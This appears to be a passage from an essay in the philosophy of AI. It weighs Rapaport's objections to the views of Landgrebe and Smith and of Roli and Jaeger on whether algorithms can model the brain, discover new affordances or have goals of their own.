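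Rapaport also doubts that the model has to be so good. Self-driving cars do not need a mathematical proof of safety to be safer than human drivers, who have no such proof either. People differ in intelligence, so a machine only has to fall within the human range. A model that left nothing out might even be a disadvantage, because an agent that could not ignore most of its surroundings would never act. On this view, every usable model already has the selectivity that Jaeger and colleagues reserve for living things.

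Landgrebe and Smith could answer that every model of the brain is inadequate, not just imperfect. Their premise that a machine must emulate the brain at all is easier to challenge, since two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods. Rapaport compares the premise to the claim that the only way to the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

Language models are an example, because their designers trained them to predict text and did not model the nervous system. According to the first edition, nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. By July 2023, Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably did this, although he did not think it understood what it wrote. The proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence that a machine can do difficult intellectual work without a model of the brain.

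### Telling mimicry from agency

Roli and colleagues consider the objection that an imitation of agency could pass for the real thing. Their example is a spot of red light at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, that jumped away whenever a visitor tried to touch it. The spot seemed to be trying to escape, but a simple feedback mechanism controlled it. Roli and colleagues answer that the agency of organisms is not an illusion of this kind, because organisational closure explains both how living things maintain and repair themselves and why they seem to have goals.

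That is a good reason to think that bacteria differ from spots of light, but it concerns what a system is rather than what it can do. To find out whether a system has organisational closure, a biologist would examine how its parts arise and whether they maintain one another. Scoring well in a game or proving a theorem could not settle the question. A program could find many new uses for an engine block without being alive, and being alive does not enable a bacterium to open a coconut.

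The claim that no algorithm can find new affordances can be read in two ways. It may mean that programs will fail at certain tasks. Evidence of competence then counts against it, including every useful action that a program discovers and its designers had not foreseen. Or it may mean only that whatever a program finds is not an affordance for the program. Evidence of competence does not count against this second claim, but the claim also gives no reason to expect the program to fail. Roli and colleagues move from the second meaning to the first when they conclude that a robot will not get its coconut open because it has no real goals.

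Goals are harder to classify. An experimenter can leave a system without a task and observe whether it takes up projects and changes them when they stop working. But whether the projects are its own, in Roli and colleagues' sense, depends on how it came to have them and whether they help it continue to exist.

Jaeger and colleagues suggest how the two kinds of claim might be connected. They hold that true motivation comes only from the risk of dying. An experimenter could give two robots the same learning program, score one on the coconuts it opened, and give the other electricity only when it opened one. If the second robot regularly found uses that the first missed, being at risk would affect ability. If it did not, Jaeger could reply that a robot with a battery still doesn't make its own parts. A fairer test would need a machine that builds and repairs its own body, and Jaeger doubts that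 anyone will soon have materials flexible enough to make one.
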